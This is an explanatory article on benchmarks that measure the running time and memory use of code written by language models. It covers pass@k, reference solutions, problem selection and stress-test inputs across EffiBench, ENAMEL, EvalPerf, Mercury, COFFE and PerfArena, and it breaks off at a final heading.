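# Efficiency-aware benchmarks for AI-generated code

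## What pass/fail tests measure and what they leave out

A code-generation benchmark is a fixed set of programming problems. A language model writes a program for each problem, a test harness runs the program and automatically checks the result, and the model's score is the share of problems solved. Most of these benchmarks check only whether the program returns the right output. Efficiency-aware benchmarks also measure how much time, and often memory, the program uses, usually by comparing it with a program written by a person.

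Inefficient code matters more as models write more of the software in daily use. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026), which ranks models by the speed, memory use and energy consumption of their code, cites Google's reports that AI generated more than 25% of the company's new code in late 2024 and 75% in 2026. A slow script that someone runs once does little harm, but a slow function in a service that answers millions of requests a day noticeably raises the electricity bill, and an ordinary correctness test will not catch it.

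### From prompt to verdict

HumanEval, which OpenAI released in 2021, set the pattern for most later correctness benchmarks. Chen, Tworek and colleagues wrote its 164 Python problems by hand (*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, 2021) because their models had trained on a large part of GitHub, which already contains solutions to many published problems. Each prompt gives the model the first line of a function, including its name and arguments, and a short description in English. One problem is to sum all the odd elements in even positions of a list, and its description includes the example that [5, 8, 7, 1] should give 12. The model writes the rest of the function, and the test harness runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a faulty or malicious program can do no damage. Each problem has an average of 7.7 unit tests, which are prepared inputs with known outputs,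 and the program passes only if every output matches.

Chen and colleagues ran the code because comparing its text with a reference solution works badly. A problem can have many correct solutions that look different. When the team tried BLEU, which measures overlap between texts, incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones.

A language model can write a different program each time it receives the same prompt, so the usual measure allows for several attempts. It is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the correctness tests. Drawing exactly k programs per problem and looking for a success gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n (200 in their experiments), count the c programs that pass, and compute

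pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

for each problem, then average over the problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs that all fail. The fraction is therefore the chance that a random handful of k holds nothing but failures.

Suppose a model writes five programs for a problem and two of them pass. Three of the ten possible pairs contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Squaring the failure rate instead gives 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, which is too low because it allows for drawing the same failed program twice. At k = 1, the formula reduces to the share of programs that pass, here 0.4. The estimator is still in use. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), which trains several cooperating models to write code in more than one language, uses it as the primary metric. It also tracks a text-similarity score during training,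 on the grounds that a pass/fail result is hard to interpret while a model is still weak.

Pass/fail benchmarks count code as correct if it passes the tests somebody wrote for it. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) describes an enlarged version of HumanEval with 80 times as many tests, on which nearly every model's pass@k dropped, by up to 28.9% at k = 100. Better tests are harder to pass, but the result is still only pass or fail, and strong models eventually pass almost every time. The largest Codex model of 2021 solved 28.8% of HumanEval with a single sample. By October 2026, Kadam's *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of 628 studies on improving model-written code, counted HumanEval among the saturated suites, where nearly every model passes and the tests can no longer separate better code from worse.

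### Two correct programs, two very different costs

*EffiBench* (Huang, Qing and colleagues, 2024) opens with an introductory programming task, merging two sorted arrays into one. Given [2, 7, 11, 15] and [5, 8, 15, 17], the program should return [2, 5, 7, 8, 11, 15, 15, 17]. The researchers gave this task to two systems in January 2024.

GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, joined the arrays end to end and bubble-sorted the result. Bubble sort passes through the list repeatedly, swapping neighbouring elements that are out of order, until the whole list is sorted. This approach does not use the most useful fact in the task description, that both arrays are already sorted. GPT-4 used it by repeatedly comparing the front elements of the two arrays and moving the smaller one to the output. Once one array is empty, the rest of the other can be added unchanged.

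Both methods return the same list and pass a unit test built on the example, but they differ in how many comparisons they make. For N elements in total, Copilot's version always makes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons. The linear merge makes at most N − 1, since each comparison sends one element to the output and the last element needs none.

| Elements in total (N) | Comparisons, bubble sort | Comparisons, linear merge (at most) |
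|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 7 |
| 20 | 190 | 19 |
| 100,000 | 4,999,950,000 | 99,999 |
| 200,000 | 19,999,900,000 | 199,999 |

On a hypothetical machine that makes ten million comparisons a second, merge sort and bubble sort can both sort 20 elements within 20 microseconds, too fast for a user to notice any difference. With 100,000 elements, merge sort takes about 0.17 seconds and bubble sort takes more than eight minutes.

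In the last two rows of the table, doubling the input doubles the work of the merge and quadruples the work of the bubble sort. Programmers describe such growth rates with O-notation. A cost f(N) is O(g(N)) if there is a constant C such that f(N) ≤ C · g(N) for every N beyond a certain size. The bubble sort's cost, N(N − 1)/2, is never more than N²/2, so it is O(N²), or quadratic. The merge is O(N), or linear. Huang and colleagues write these as O((n+m)²) and O(n+m), where n and m are the lengths of the two arrays.

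O-notation drops the constant C, which simplifies analysis but is sometimes misleading in practice. A program that needs 100N steps is linear and a program that needs N²/2 steps is quadratic, yet the quadratic one does less work on any input shorter than 200 elements. Constant factors can also be large enough to matter by themselves. On binary-trees, one of the compute-heavy tasks in PerfArena, Rua and colleagues found that the median Python solution ran about 51 times as long as the median C++ solution. Some of that gap may come from differences in method, but much of it is probably due to the language. Running time, the time a program takes from start to finish on a given machine and input, depends on both growth rate and constant factor, and timing alone cannot separate their effects.

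Efficiency also includes memory use. The simplest measure is peak memory, the most memory a program holds at any moment during its run. The two merging programs barely differ in peak memory because each builds one output list with room for every element, so memory grows as O(N) for both. Other programs run faster by storing results that they would otherwise compute again, and a benchmark that measures only running time would miss the extra memory they use.

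Programs that pass the same HumanEval tests can differ greatly in efficiency. *On Evaluating the Efficiency of Source Code Generated by LLMs* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines a problem that requires finding the largest prime number in a list. To test whether a number is prime, GPT-3.5's program tries divisors up to the number's square root, while the program from Code Llama, an open model from Meta, tries every smaller number. Both programs pass, but for the prime 1,000,003 the first needs 999 divisions and the second needs 1,000,001. Timing them on the existing tests would have shown little difference because, as Niu and colleagues point out, HumanEval's inputs are so small that a better growth rate hardly affects the running time.

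### Why speed needs a limit that somebody sets

Software engineers have long separated what a program must do from how well it must do it, though they disagree about the labels. *SWEBOK v4*, the IEEE Computer Society's guide to the field, defines the distinction using a hypothetical computer with infinite speed, unlimited memory, no cost and no failures. Requirements that would still need stating for that computer are functional. The rest are non-functional, because they exist only due to the limits of real technology. The bubble sort and the merge would be equally good on the hypothetical computer. A plain unit test doesn't measure the effects of real technology's limits, so it doesn't distinguish between them either.

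*On Non-Functional Requirements* (Glinz, 2007) surveys existing definitions of the term, finds no consensus, and defines a non-functional requirement as an attribute of, or a constraint on, a system. It puts performance requirements, which concern timing, speed, volume and throughput, in their own category because people broadly agree on how to measure performance. For qualities such as usability or maintainability, the parties to a project first have to agree on a measure. This difference helps explain why efficiency is an attractive target for benchmarks.

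ISO/IEC 25010, the international standard for software quality, similarly separates correctness from efficiency (ISO/IEC, 2023). It lists nine product characteristics. One of them, functional suitability, includes functional correctness, which is the capability to provide accurate results. (The benchmarks use the term more narrowly, for a program that returns the required output on every test input.) Performance efficiency is a separate characteristic that covers time behaviour, resource utilization and capacity. A 2026 draft of the companion standard on measurement also lists the measures for correctness separately from those for time and resources (ISO/IEC, 2026).

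A product has performance efficiency if it performs its functions within *specified* time and throughput parameters. The standard cannot supply the figures because the right ones depend on the job.

A program that returns the required output on every test input cannot be made more correct on those tests, but it may be possible to make it faster. Merging lists into an output of N elements takes at least N steps, because the program has to write each element, so the running time cannot grow more slowly than linearly. A tighter loop or a compiled language can still reduce the constant factor, and nothing in the code shows when the program is fast enough. Someone has to decide that based on what the program is for and how long its users will wait.

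*SWEBOK v4* treats that decision as a question of economics. A system's value to its users varies with its performance between a fail point, below which further deterioration does no additional harm, and a perfection point, above which further improvement brings no benefit. A stated requirement lies somewhere between the two, and the guide calls its exact position "usually arbitrary", often no more than what a client feels entitled to ask for at the price. Software that misses the requirement usually still has some value, and software that exceeds it may be worth considerably more. If the bubble sort merges 20 elements once a night, it is already above the perfection point, and a faster version would bring no benefit. If it merges 100,000 elements while a visitor waits for a web page, it is below the fail point.

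This is a good argument for grading speed, since a single threshold treats all results on the same side of it as equal. But a benchmark has no client or waiting visitor, so its designers cannot know where the perfection point lies, and a score that keeps rising with speed will reward improvements that nobody needs. Those improvements may also make the code more complex and harder to modify, which according to the guide often happens when optimizing for speed.

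### The contest time limit as a first efficiency test

Time limits made efficiency part of pass/fail testing long before anyone graded it. Programming contests use automatic judges that stop a program after a fixed time and reject it, so a correct but slow solution scores nothing. Chen and colleagues followed this practice when they tested Codex on APPS, a large collection of coding-challenge problems, with a three-second limit. On interview-level problems, with 1,000 samples per problem, the model solved 3.70% within the limit. The figure rises to 7.94% when it includes programs that timed out on some tests but gave no wrong answers. Timeouts therefore account for more than half of the possible successes. We don't know whether the stopped programs' answers would have been correct, and their running times are censored, meaning known only to exceed the limit.

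A time limit turns a non-functional requirement into a pass/fail test. It catches gross inefficiency if the inputs are large enough, but little else. Assuming ten million comparisons a second, a three-second limit would reject a bubble sort only on inputs of about 7,750 elements or more. Two programs that take 0.01 and 2.9 seconds would get the same mark, and changing the limit would still leave programs on the same side of it indistinguishable.

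Efficiency-aware benchmarks measure how long each correct program takes. The ISO standard leaves the limit for others to specify, and most of these benchmarks compare the program with another program instead of setting one. Kadam, who maps measures of code quality onto the standard, likewise treats efficiency as running time and memory relative to a reference solution.

EffiBench appeared in February 2024 and the study by Niu and colleagues in April. Mercury, ENAMEL and EvalPerf also appeared that year. COFFE, EffiBench-X, GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency followed in 2025, and PerfArena in November 2026.

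## Choosing the problems and the reference solutions

The designers of an efficiency-aware benchmark have to choose its problems and reference solutions before timing any program. The reference solutions are the programs against which the time or memory use of other programs is compared. Either choice can decide the result, because a problem is no use for measuring efficiency if all correct programs run equally fast on it, and an ordinary program looks fast if the reference is slow.

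### Which problems leave room for a faster program

HumanEval's problems are convenient to reuse because they already come with tests, but some leave no room for improvement. *How Efficient is LLM-Generated Code?* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) introduces ENAMEL, a benchmark built from HumanEval that leaves out 22 of its 164 problems because a program can solve them in constant time, meaning the number of steps does not grow with the input. Such programs finish so quickly that hardware fluctuations hide any difference between them, and all models do well on these problems anyway.

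Of the 142 remaining problems, 20 have an algorithm with a much lower growth rate than the obvious one. Another 75 can be solved faster with a better implementation, sometimes through a small trick. For example, to count the uppercase vowels at even positions in a string, an efficient Python program uses the built-in function `str.translate` instead of simply counting. About 47 problems are in neither group, so ENAMEL's rule is fairly lenient. It keeps a problem whose only sensible method takes linear time, even though most correct programs for that problem will take about the same time.

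To build EvalPerf, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024) measured the room for improvement directly in *Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation*. They started with 563 problems from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add more rigorous tests to HumanEval and to MBPP, a similar set of short Python exercises. For each problem they collected correct programs written by language models, ran them on large inputs and counted the processor instructions that each one executed. They kept a problem only if every program executed more than 10,000 instructions, about as many as it takes to print "hello world", and if the programs fell into at least four groups with clearly different instruction counts. Only 121 problems met both conditions.

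For PerfArena, Rua and colleagues used the running times of human programmers. LeetCode, a website where people practise programming problems for job interviews, provides a histogram of running times for the accepted submissions to each problem. Rua and colleagues took 1,973 public LeetCode problems and looked at the Python submissions. A problem had to meet three conditions:

- The median submission takes at least 10 milliseconds, since shorter times are hard to measure reliably.
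- The 95th percentile (a slow submission) is at least 10 milliseconds above the 10th percentile (a fast one).
- The times fall into at least 15 of the histogram's intervals, so that the percentiles are not too coarse.

The team also dropped problems that LeetCode's judge could not time reliably, leaving 886, and then 22 that require a paid subscription, leaving 864. It ranked these by the ratio of the 95th percentile to the 10th and kept the top 33 at each of LeetCode's three difficulty levels, 99 in all.

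Suppose fast and slow submissions take 20 and 400 milliseconds on one problem, and 2,000 and 2,400 on another. The absolute gaps are similar, but the ratios are 20 and 1.2, so only the first problem would rank highly. The ratio also has the advantage of staying the same when something multiplies all the times equally, such as a larger number of test cases. A fixed overhead, however, would pull the ratio towards 1.

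This is the most careful filter of the group. Rua and colleagues chose problems on which programs differ a lot in efficiency, so the gaps between models are probably wider on these 99 than on a typical LeetCode problem. They based the choice on Python submissions, and the differences may be smaller in some of the other six languages they test.

The other benchmarks don't check for a spread in running times. Huang and colleagues selected EffiBench's problems by topic. They collected LeetCode problems and dropped those that rarely come up in interviews, which left 2,605. Of these, 1,146 were tagged with a standard textbook technique, such as sorting, binary search or dynamic programming (solving a problem by storing the answers to smaller versions of it). EffiBench consists of the 1,000 for which the team obtained a solution that would run outside LeetCode. But a topic tag only names a technique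 that solves the problem, and the alternatives may be barely slower. Fewer than half of the LeetCode problems that Rua and colleagues examined passed their thresholds, so many of EffiBench's problems would probably fail them too.

*Mercury* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2024) filters LeetCode problems mostly for ease of testing. It keeps only problems with at least two past solutions, simple data structures and a single correct output for every input. This left 1,889 problems. The team randomly selected 256 of them for evaluation, balanced by difficulty, and set the rest aside for training models.

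In *COFFE*, Peng, Wan and colleagues (2025) were concerned about problems that no model can solve. Under the usual correctness gate, only programs that pass the correctness tests receive efficiency credit, so these problems give no running times to compare. COFFE has 398 problems that ask for a single function, including all 164 from HumanEval, even the constant-time ones that ENAMEL leaves out. It also has 358 that ask for a whole program, taken from two collections of contest problems. To choose the whole-program problems, Peng and colleagues had 14 models attempt each candidate, discarded 2,271 that every model failed, and from the larger collection kept 300 that more of the models could solve. This guarantees some correct programs, but it favours easy problems, which may have less room for a clever algorithm.

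Qing, Zhu and colleagues (2025) took the 623 problems in *EffiBench-X* from five programming contest and practice sites, including Codeforces, AtCoder and LeetCode. This is a reasonable shortcut to suitable problems, because contests often set time limits that rule out slow algorithms, but the team didn't measure how much correct solutions to each problem differ in speed.

### Seven yardsticks and the questions they answer

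After choosing the problems, the designers need something to compare the generated programs with. The benchmarks all report some kind of relative efficiency, but a good score means something different on each.

| Benchmark | What it compares a program with | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| EffiBench | The top-starred solution on LeetCode's forum | Is it as efficient as a popular human solution? |
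| Mercury | Past LeetCode submissions, 18.4 per problem on average | Where does it fall in the range of what people submit? |
| ENAMEL | A solution that a human expert wrote for speed | How close is it to the best known method? |
| EvalPerf | A graded set of model-written solutions | Is it fast compared with what models usually write? |
| COFFE | The fastest solution supplied with the problem | Does it beat the best one in the collection? |
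| EffiBench-X | The best human solution found for each measure | How close is it to strong contest code? |
| PerfArena | Programs that other models wrote in the same language | Which model writes the fastest code? |

Huang and colleagues describe EffiBench's reference solutions as the most efficient on LeetCode, but they selected the solutions by star count. People may also star a solution because it is short or well explained, so we don't know how close these programs are to the fastest available.

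Mercury compares each generated program with a collection of submissions instead of a single program. Du and colleagues ran the submissions on their own machines and scored each generated program by where its runtime fell between the slowest and the fastest. The score depends heavily on which submissions were collected, especially for problems with only a few. For example, one extremely slow submission raises the score of nearly every program.

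ENAMEL's expert first designed the best algorithm for each problem, then wrote and ran several implementations and kept the fastest. These reference solutions set the highest standard in the table, but Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove them optimal. A generated program that runs faster than the reference can score above 1. The expert optimized only for time. Many fast algorithms use extra memory, so a benchmark that measured both time and memory might need a separate reference for each.

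For each problem and language in EffiBench-X, Qing and colleagues use separate human reference solutions for the lowest running time, the lowest peak memory and the lowest memory integral, which is memory use summed over the whole run. These can be three different programs, in which case perhaps no single program could match all three, and a generated program that falls short on one measure may reflect a sensible trade-off.

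Some of these human solutions are machine translations. Where a problem lacked a human solution in one of EffiBench-X's six languages, OpenAI's o3-mini translated one from another language, with instructions to preserve the algorithm and not to optimize. The team submitted solutions to the original sites where possible and kept only those that the sites accepted. A literal translation can pass that check and still be slower than one written by a specialist in the language, which would make the reference easier to match.

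EvalPerf uses only model-written reference solutions. Liu and colleagues sampled 50 programs per problem from each of 21 open models, grouped the correct ones by how much computation they used, and kept the slowest program in each group as a reference. A score of 80% means roughly that the new program is at least as efficient as 80% of those samples. This scoring usefully distinguishes intermediate levels of efficiency, but a program gets full marks as soon as it beats the slowest program in the fastest group. If none of the samples uses the best algorithm, a program that does gets no extra credit. Qiu and colleagues rejected model-written references for ENAMEL because the models of the time were still far from expert-level efficiency.

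PerfArena's results have a similar limitation. Rua and colleagues compare models with each other on the same problem in the same language, and report, for instance, how much longer other models' programs run than those of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A developer choosing a model needs this information, but the ranking will not show whether every model missed the same fast algorithm.

### How much the reference matters

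HumanEval's canonical solutions, which are supplied with the problems and only had to be correct, show how large the effect can be. Qiu and colleagues scored them as if a model had written them, using a measure called eff@1. A program scores 1 if it is as fast as the expert's solution, and 0 if it is wrong or times out on every timed input.

| Solutions | pass@1 | eff@1 |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval canonical | 0.908 | 0.455 |
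| HumanEval+ canonical | 0.972 | 0.513 |
| ENAMEL expert | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Under ENAMEL's stricter tests, 11 of the HumanEval solutions were wrong and 34 exceeded the time limit, so most of the lost credit is due to slowness.

GPT-4 scored 0.454 on the same scale, almost the same as HumanEval's canonical solutions. It solved fewer problems, with a pass@1 of 0.831, so its correct programs were slightly more efficient on average (0.55 against 0.50). GPT-4 would have looked about as efficient as the human programmers if the benchmark had used the canonical solutions as its reference, but it received less than half of the available credit when measured against the expert's solutions.

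COFFE may show the same effect. Peng and colleagues calculate speed-up by dividing the reference solution's instruction count by the generated program's, so a value above 1 means the generated program executes fewer instructions. On the single-function problems, which have one supplied solution each, all 18 model versions averaged above 1, and GPT-4o reached 8.28. On the whole-program problems, which have about 67 supplied solutions each, only three versions did, and GPT-4o fell to 1.11.

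Peng and colleagues conclude that models are worse at writing efficient whole programs. That may be true, but the best of 67 solutions is also much harder to beat than the only one available. The two sets of problems also differ, so we can't tell from these figures what explains the result. Rescoring the whole programs against one randomly chosen solution per problem would help.

### The shortest palindrome, two ways

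One problem in ENAMEL is to find the shortest palindrome that begins with a given string. For `banana`, the answer is `bananab`. A program can find it by locating the longest palindrome at the end of the string, here `anana`, and appending the letters before it in reverse order.

The canonical solution in HumanEval+ tries every ending of the string, from longest to shortest, reversing each one and checking whether the result is the same. For a string of n letters, it may have to reverse n letters, then n − 1, and so on, for a total of n(n + 1)/2. The running time therefore grows quadratically. With 100,000 letters, it may reverse about five billion.

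The expert's solution joins the reversed string, a separator and the original string, which for `banana` gives `ananab|banana`. It then applies the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, a standard method for searching text. At each character, the algorithm records how many of the most recent characters match the beginning of the joined string, which gives 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5.

The final 5 means that the last five letters of `banana` match the first five letters of its reversal. An ending that equals its own reversal is a palindrome, so `anana` is the longest palindrome at the end of `banana`. The program then appends the reversed string, `ananab`, to the remaining `b` to get the answer, `bananab`.

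When a match can't be extended, the algorithm falls back to a shorter match it has already recorded instead of starting again. The match grows by at most one per character and every fallback shortens it, so there can't be more fallbacks than characters. The joined string has 2n + 1 characters, so a string of 100,000 letters takes at most about 400,000 steps.

For a single word, the canonical solution is probably faster, because Python reverses a string in compiled code, while the expert's loop goes through the characters one at a time in the much slower interpreter. The expert's program is a good reference only if the test inputs are long and make the canonical solution try many endings.

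### Problems that models may have seen before

A model can also produce the fast solution because it saw that solution in training. EffiBench, Mercury and PerfArena all use public LeetCode problems, whose solutions people post and discuss online. Qing and colleagues argue that results on these problems, and on benchmarks built on HumanEval and MBPP, reflect memorization rather than reasoning or optimization. The *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a recent coding model, still uses Mercury's 256 problems to measure efficiency.

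Qiu and colleagues avoided LeetCode and similar sites for this reason. They kept HumanEval's public problems but paired them with new expert solutions that no model had seen. To support this choice, they compare Code Llama 34B's scores of 0.336 on EffiBench, 0.424 on Mercury and 0.268 on ENAMEL. They attribute the lower ENAMEL score to its unseen solutions.

This comparison is weak evidence because the three benchmarks use different problems, references and formulas. EffiBench's figure also covers only correct programs, while the other two count failures as zero. ENAMEL could simply have references that are harder to match.

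It's also unclear whether having seen a problem helps a model write efficient code for it. Huang and colleagues suspect that optimal solutions are a small minority of the training data, so models mostly learn the slower, more common ones. If so, a model might remember a LeetCode problem well and still reproduce an inefficient solution. A more direct test would compare the same model's efficiency on similar problems published before and after its training cutoff.

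New problems would avoid the issue, at least for a while. Qing and colleagues favoured problems released after October 2023, a date they chose with models such as GPT-4o and o1 in mind. Models released in 2026 have very likely trained on later data, so the date no longer offers much protection. ENAMEL's expert solutions have been public since its release, so it has the same difficulty.

Keeping a benchmark fresh therefore means repeating much of the work. Someone has to write each problem, its correctness tests and a fast reference solution, and matching ENAMEL's standard requires an expert. Qiu and colleagues considered crowd-sourcing but doubted that it would produce good enough problems. They also admit that their approach is hard to scale, and suggest working with private programming contests whose solutions are not public.

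A new problem also has no history of human submissions. The filter that Rua and colleagues used for PerfArena needs many accepted solutions to estimate percentiles, and by the time a problem has that many, its fast solutions are probably online. Mercury also needs past submissions. EvalPerf's method would work on an unpublished problem because it takes its solutions from models, but it needs up to 1,050 sampled programs per problem and can only set a standard that those models already reach.

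## Writing inputs that separate fast code from slow code

Even with a suitable problem and a fast reference solution, a benchmark can't separate fast code from slow code if its test inputs are too easy, as HumanEval's small ones are. Benchmark designers need stress inputs, which are large or awkward enough to make inefficient code noticeably slower. Writing them is harder than it sounds, and according to a July 2026 study, four well-known benchmarks mostly lack them.

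### Three numbers that sum to zero

In one HumanEval problem, the code must determine whether a list contains three numbers, at different positions, that sum to zero. The description includes the example [2, 4, −5, 3, 9, 7], where the answer is True because 2, −5 and 3 sum to zero.

HumanEval's canonical solution uses three nested loops to try every group of three numbers. A list of n numbers contains n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 such groups, so the running time is O(n³).

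ENAMEL's expert solution needs only two loops and a set, a data structure whose lookup time stays roughly constant as it grows. For each number x, the program goes through the numbers y that come after it and stores −x − y, the third number that would bring the sum to zero. If a later y is already in the set, then x, that y and an earlier y sum to zero. In the example, with x = 2, the program reads 4 and stores −6, reads −5 and stores 3, then reads 3, finds it in the set and returns True. The program makes at most about n²/2 checks, so its running time is quadratic.

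If no three numbers sum to zero, both programs have to search the whole list:

| Numbers in the list | Checks, three loops | Checks, two loops and a set |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 14 |
| 100 | 161,700 | 4,949 |
| 2,000 | 1,331,334,000 | 1,998,999 |

At ten million checks a second, the first program takes more than two minutes on the longest list, and the second takes 0.2 seconds. On a list of six numbers, their running times differ by less than a microsecond. The second program may be slower there, since storing a value in a set takes longer than adding three numbers.

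### Why a large input can still be easy

Both programs stop as soon as they find an answer. If the first three numbers sum to zero, the cubic program finishes after one check, even on a list of a million numbers.

Random lists have nearly the same problem. Suppose a generator picks 2,000 random whole numbers between −100 and 100. The cubic program starts with the first two numbers and looks for a third that completes the sum. If the required third number lies within the range, each number checked has a 1 in 201 chance of matching it, so the program usually finishes within a few hundred checks instead of 1.33 billion.

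A better stress input is a list of 2,000 odd numbers, some positive and some negative. The sum of three odd numbers is odd, so it can't be zero, and both programs have to search to the end. Designing this input requires thinking about where the slow program would stop.

Text search shows the same effect. Qiu and colleagues point out that a brute-force search for a string of m letters in a text of n letters takes time proportional to n + m on random strings, but to n × m in the worst case. The brute-force program tries each position in the text and compares letters until two differ. In random text, the first letter usually differs, so the program needs about 1.04 comparisons per position. If the text is instead 100,000 copies of the letter `a`, and the search string is 999 copies of `a` followed by a `b`, the program makes 1,000 comparisons at each of 99,001 positions, or about 99 million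 in total. A test that used only random text would make this program look as good as a much better algorithm.

The right input also depends on the problem. A long run of `a`s is the easiest input for the shortest-palindrome problem, because the string is already a palindrome and the slow canonical solution returns it immediately. A random string works well because it rarely ends in a long palindrome, so the program has to try nearly every ending.

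Qiu and colleagues measured the effect on the problem of checking whether a number is prime. They tested two flawed programs. One is correct but slow, because it looks for factors in time proportional to the number. The other is fast but wrong, because it uses Fermat's test, which checks for a property that all primes share with a few other numbers, such as 561. The table gives the programs' eff@1 scores, where 1 means as fast as the expert's solution.

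| Test inputs | Slow but correct | Fast but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.91 | 1.25 |
| Expert-written | 0.17 | 0.00 |

Half of all random numbers are even, so a program that looks for factors can often stop at 2. Random inputs also rarely include composite numbers that pass Fermat's test, so the incorrect program passed the correctness tests and scored higher than the expert's. The team chose this one problem to illustrate the point, but it shows that weak inputs can reverse a ranking as well as make differences between programs harder to see.

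### ENAMEL's levels

Using the largest possible inputs creates another problem, because a benchmark has to stop programs that run too long, and on a huge input it would stop all but the best. A fairly good program and a terrible one would then get the same result, as they do under a contest time limit.

ENAMEL tests each program on four levels of increasing input size. Level 0 has eight small but tricky inputs that check correctness. Levels 1 to 3 have four inputs each and measure efficiency. All levels of a problem share one time limit, which is twice the expert solution's time on its slowest input. If a program exceeds the limit, ENAMEL skips the remaining levels because their inputs are larger. It records how far the program got and still counts the program as correct if it passed level 0.

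Qiu and colleagues illustrate the levels with the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. They chose the input sizes so that each level rules out one more method of finding the n-th number.

| Level | Largest n | Method that passes this level but fails the next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Plain recursion |
| 1 | 30 | Adding up from the start |
| 2 | 9,000 | Repeated squaring of a matrix |
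| 3 | 10,000 | None: the doubling method passes every level |

Plain recursion recomputes the two previous Fibonacci numbers from scratch at every call, so it makes 177 function calls for n = 10 and about 2.7 million for n = 30. Adding up from the start takes about 30 additions for n = 30, but about 9,000 at level 2. The doubling method uses a formula to jump from the k-th number to the 2k-th, so it reaches the 10,000th in about 14 steps. The time limit is only twice what the doubling method needs, so 9,000 additions are too many.

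The gap between the last two levels is narrow. Matrix squaring and doubling both take a number of steps proportional to log n, and the expert separated them with inputs only 11% larger. A slightly different machine or version of Python could probably move a program from one level to the other. The lower levels separate methods with different growth rates, so they should be much less sensitive to such changes.

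The expert first had ChatGPT draft a generator, a short program that produces test inputs, and then added any corner cases or worst case that random inputs would miss. This takes expert judgement on every problem, but it seems to have worked, since 34 HumanEval solutions and 27 of the improved solutions in HumanEval+ exceeded the time limit.

### Inputs written by language models

The other benchmarks leave most of this work to language models. For EvalPerf, Liu and colleagues had a model write, for each problem, an input generator that takes a size as its argument. They then increased the size until the programs reached a limit on time or memory. This is a good way to find a suitable size automatically, but whether the inputs also reach the worst case depends on how well the model analyzed the problem.

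For EffiBench, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo write a test generator for each problem, telling it to vary the size and distribution of the inputs and to include edge cases. They had considered asking a model for the test inputs directly, but this used too many tokens and the tests were often wrong. The benchmark comes with 100 tests per problem, and users can generate more. Qiu and colleagues found that the tests in EffiBench and Mercury, which also uses model-written generators, were mostly random.

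COFFE has the most elaborate method. Peng and colleagues saw two obstacles: a model can't write out a list of a million numbers, and long inputs often break the rules of the problem. Their system works in three steps:

1. A model reads a correct solution and adds assertions to it, which are statements that stop the program if an input breaks a rule, such as `assert n > 0`. The existing correctness tests have to pass all of them.
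2. The model writes the stress inputs as code. For a single function this can be one expression, such as `[random.randint(1, 100000) for _ in range(1000000)]`, which produces a million numbers. A whole program may read a different number of inputs depending on the earlier ones, so there the model writes a generator function. The system runs every input through the solution and its assertions.
3. If inputs keep violating the same assertion, a model acts as judge and decides whether the inputs or the assertion is wrong, and the system regenerates whichever is at fault.

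About 99% of the resulting inputs ran without error. For simpler prompting methods, the figure was between 65% and 95%.

The team generated 20 stress inputs per problem and kept the five that took the most processor instructions to process. These may not be the inputs that separate good code from bad, since every program does about the same amount of work to read a million numbers. The example expression is also random, so it has the weaknesses described above.

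To check how well the inputs separate programs, Peng and colleagues had two models write 20 programs for each problem and calculated the variation in instruction counts as a percentage of the average. For Llama 3.1's single functions, the variation rose from 19% on the original correctness tests to 27% on the stress inputs, but for its whole programs it rose only from 16% to 18%. GPT-4o's results were similar. The improvement is modest, especially for whole programs, perhaps because contest organizers had already included demanding inputs in the original tests. On those problems, most of the simpler methods produced stress inputs that separated the programs less well than the original tests did.

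### A re-examination of four benchmarks

Le, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, tested whether the inputs in EffiBench, ENAMEL, EvalPerf and Mercury can reveal differences in speed. For each of 1,538 tasks, they paired the canonical solution with a "performant" version that should be faster. If a benchmark's tests cannot show that the performant version is faster, they are unlikely to reveal a speed improvement in a model's program either.

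Le and colleagues ran each program 30 times on the benchmark's own tests. They compared the times with the Mann–Whitney test, which pairs every time from one program with every time from the other, for 900 pairs. If the programs are equally fast, each should have the shorter time in about half the pairs. The test gives the probability that chance would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one. The team counted the performant version as significantly faster if this probability was below 5%.

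| Benchmark | Tasks | Performant version significantly faster | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EffiBench | 1,000 | 56 | 5.6% |
| ENAMEL | 164 | 11 | 6.7% |
| EvalPerf | 118 | 16 | 13.6% |
| Mercury | 256 | 11 | 4.3% |
| All | 1,538 | 94 | 6.1% |

A few of the 94 could be due to chance, but 92 have what the team classes as a large effect, which chance would rarely produce with 30 runs each. "Large" means that the performant version is faster in most of the pairs, though possibly only slightly. The average improvement on the significant tasks ranged from 6.6% to 27.1%, depending on the benchmark.

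To find out why the other 1,444 tasks showed no gain, two of the researchers read the code for a sample of 308.

| What the performant version changes | Tasks |
|---|---|
| A different algorithm | 183 |
| A different data structure | 26 |
| Renaming, reordering or other tidying | 80 |
| A built-in function in place of equivalent code | 4 |
| Nothing: the two programs are identical | 15 |

Le and colleagues saw no reason to expect a difference in speed in 99 of the 308 tasks. In one of these, Mercury's supposedly faster program only puts the conditions in a different order. The other 209 tasks contain changes that could plausibly affect speed, and the researchers blame the tests for not showing a difference. Two language models classified the remaining 1,136 tasks and labeled 76% and 74% of them as containing such changes.

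The study's examples support this explanation. In the tests the study used for the sum-to-zero problem, the longest list has six numbers. In an EffiBench problem, the task is to find the longest stretch of a string without a repeated character, and the longest test string has ten characters. Timing two algorithms on inputs this small reveals little about them, however many times the timing is repeated.

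### What the 6% figure measures

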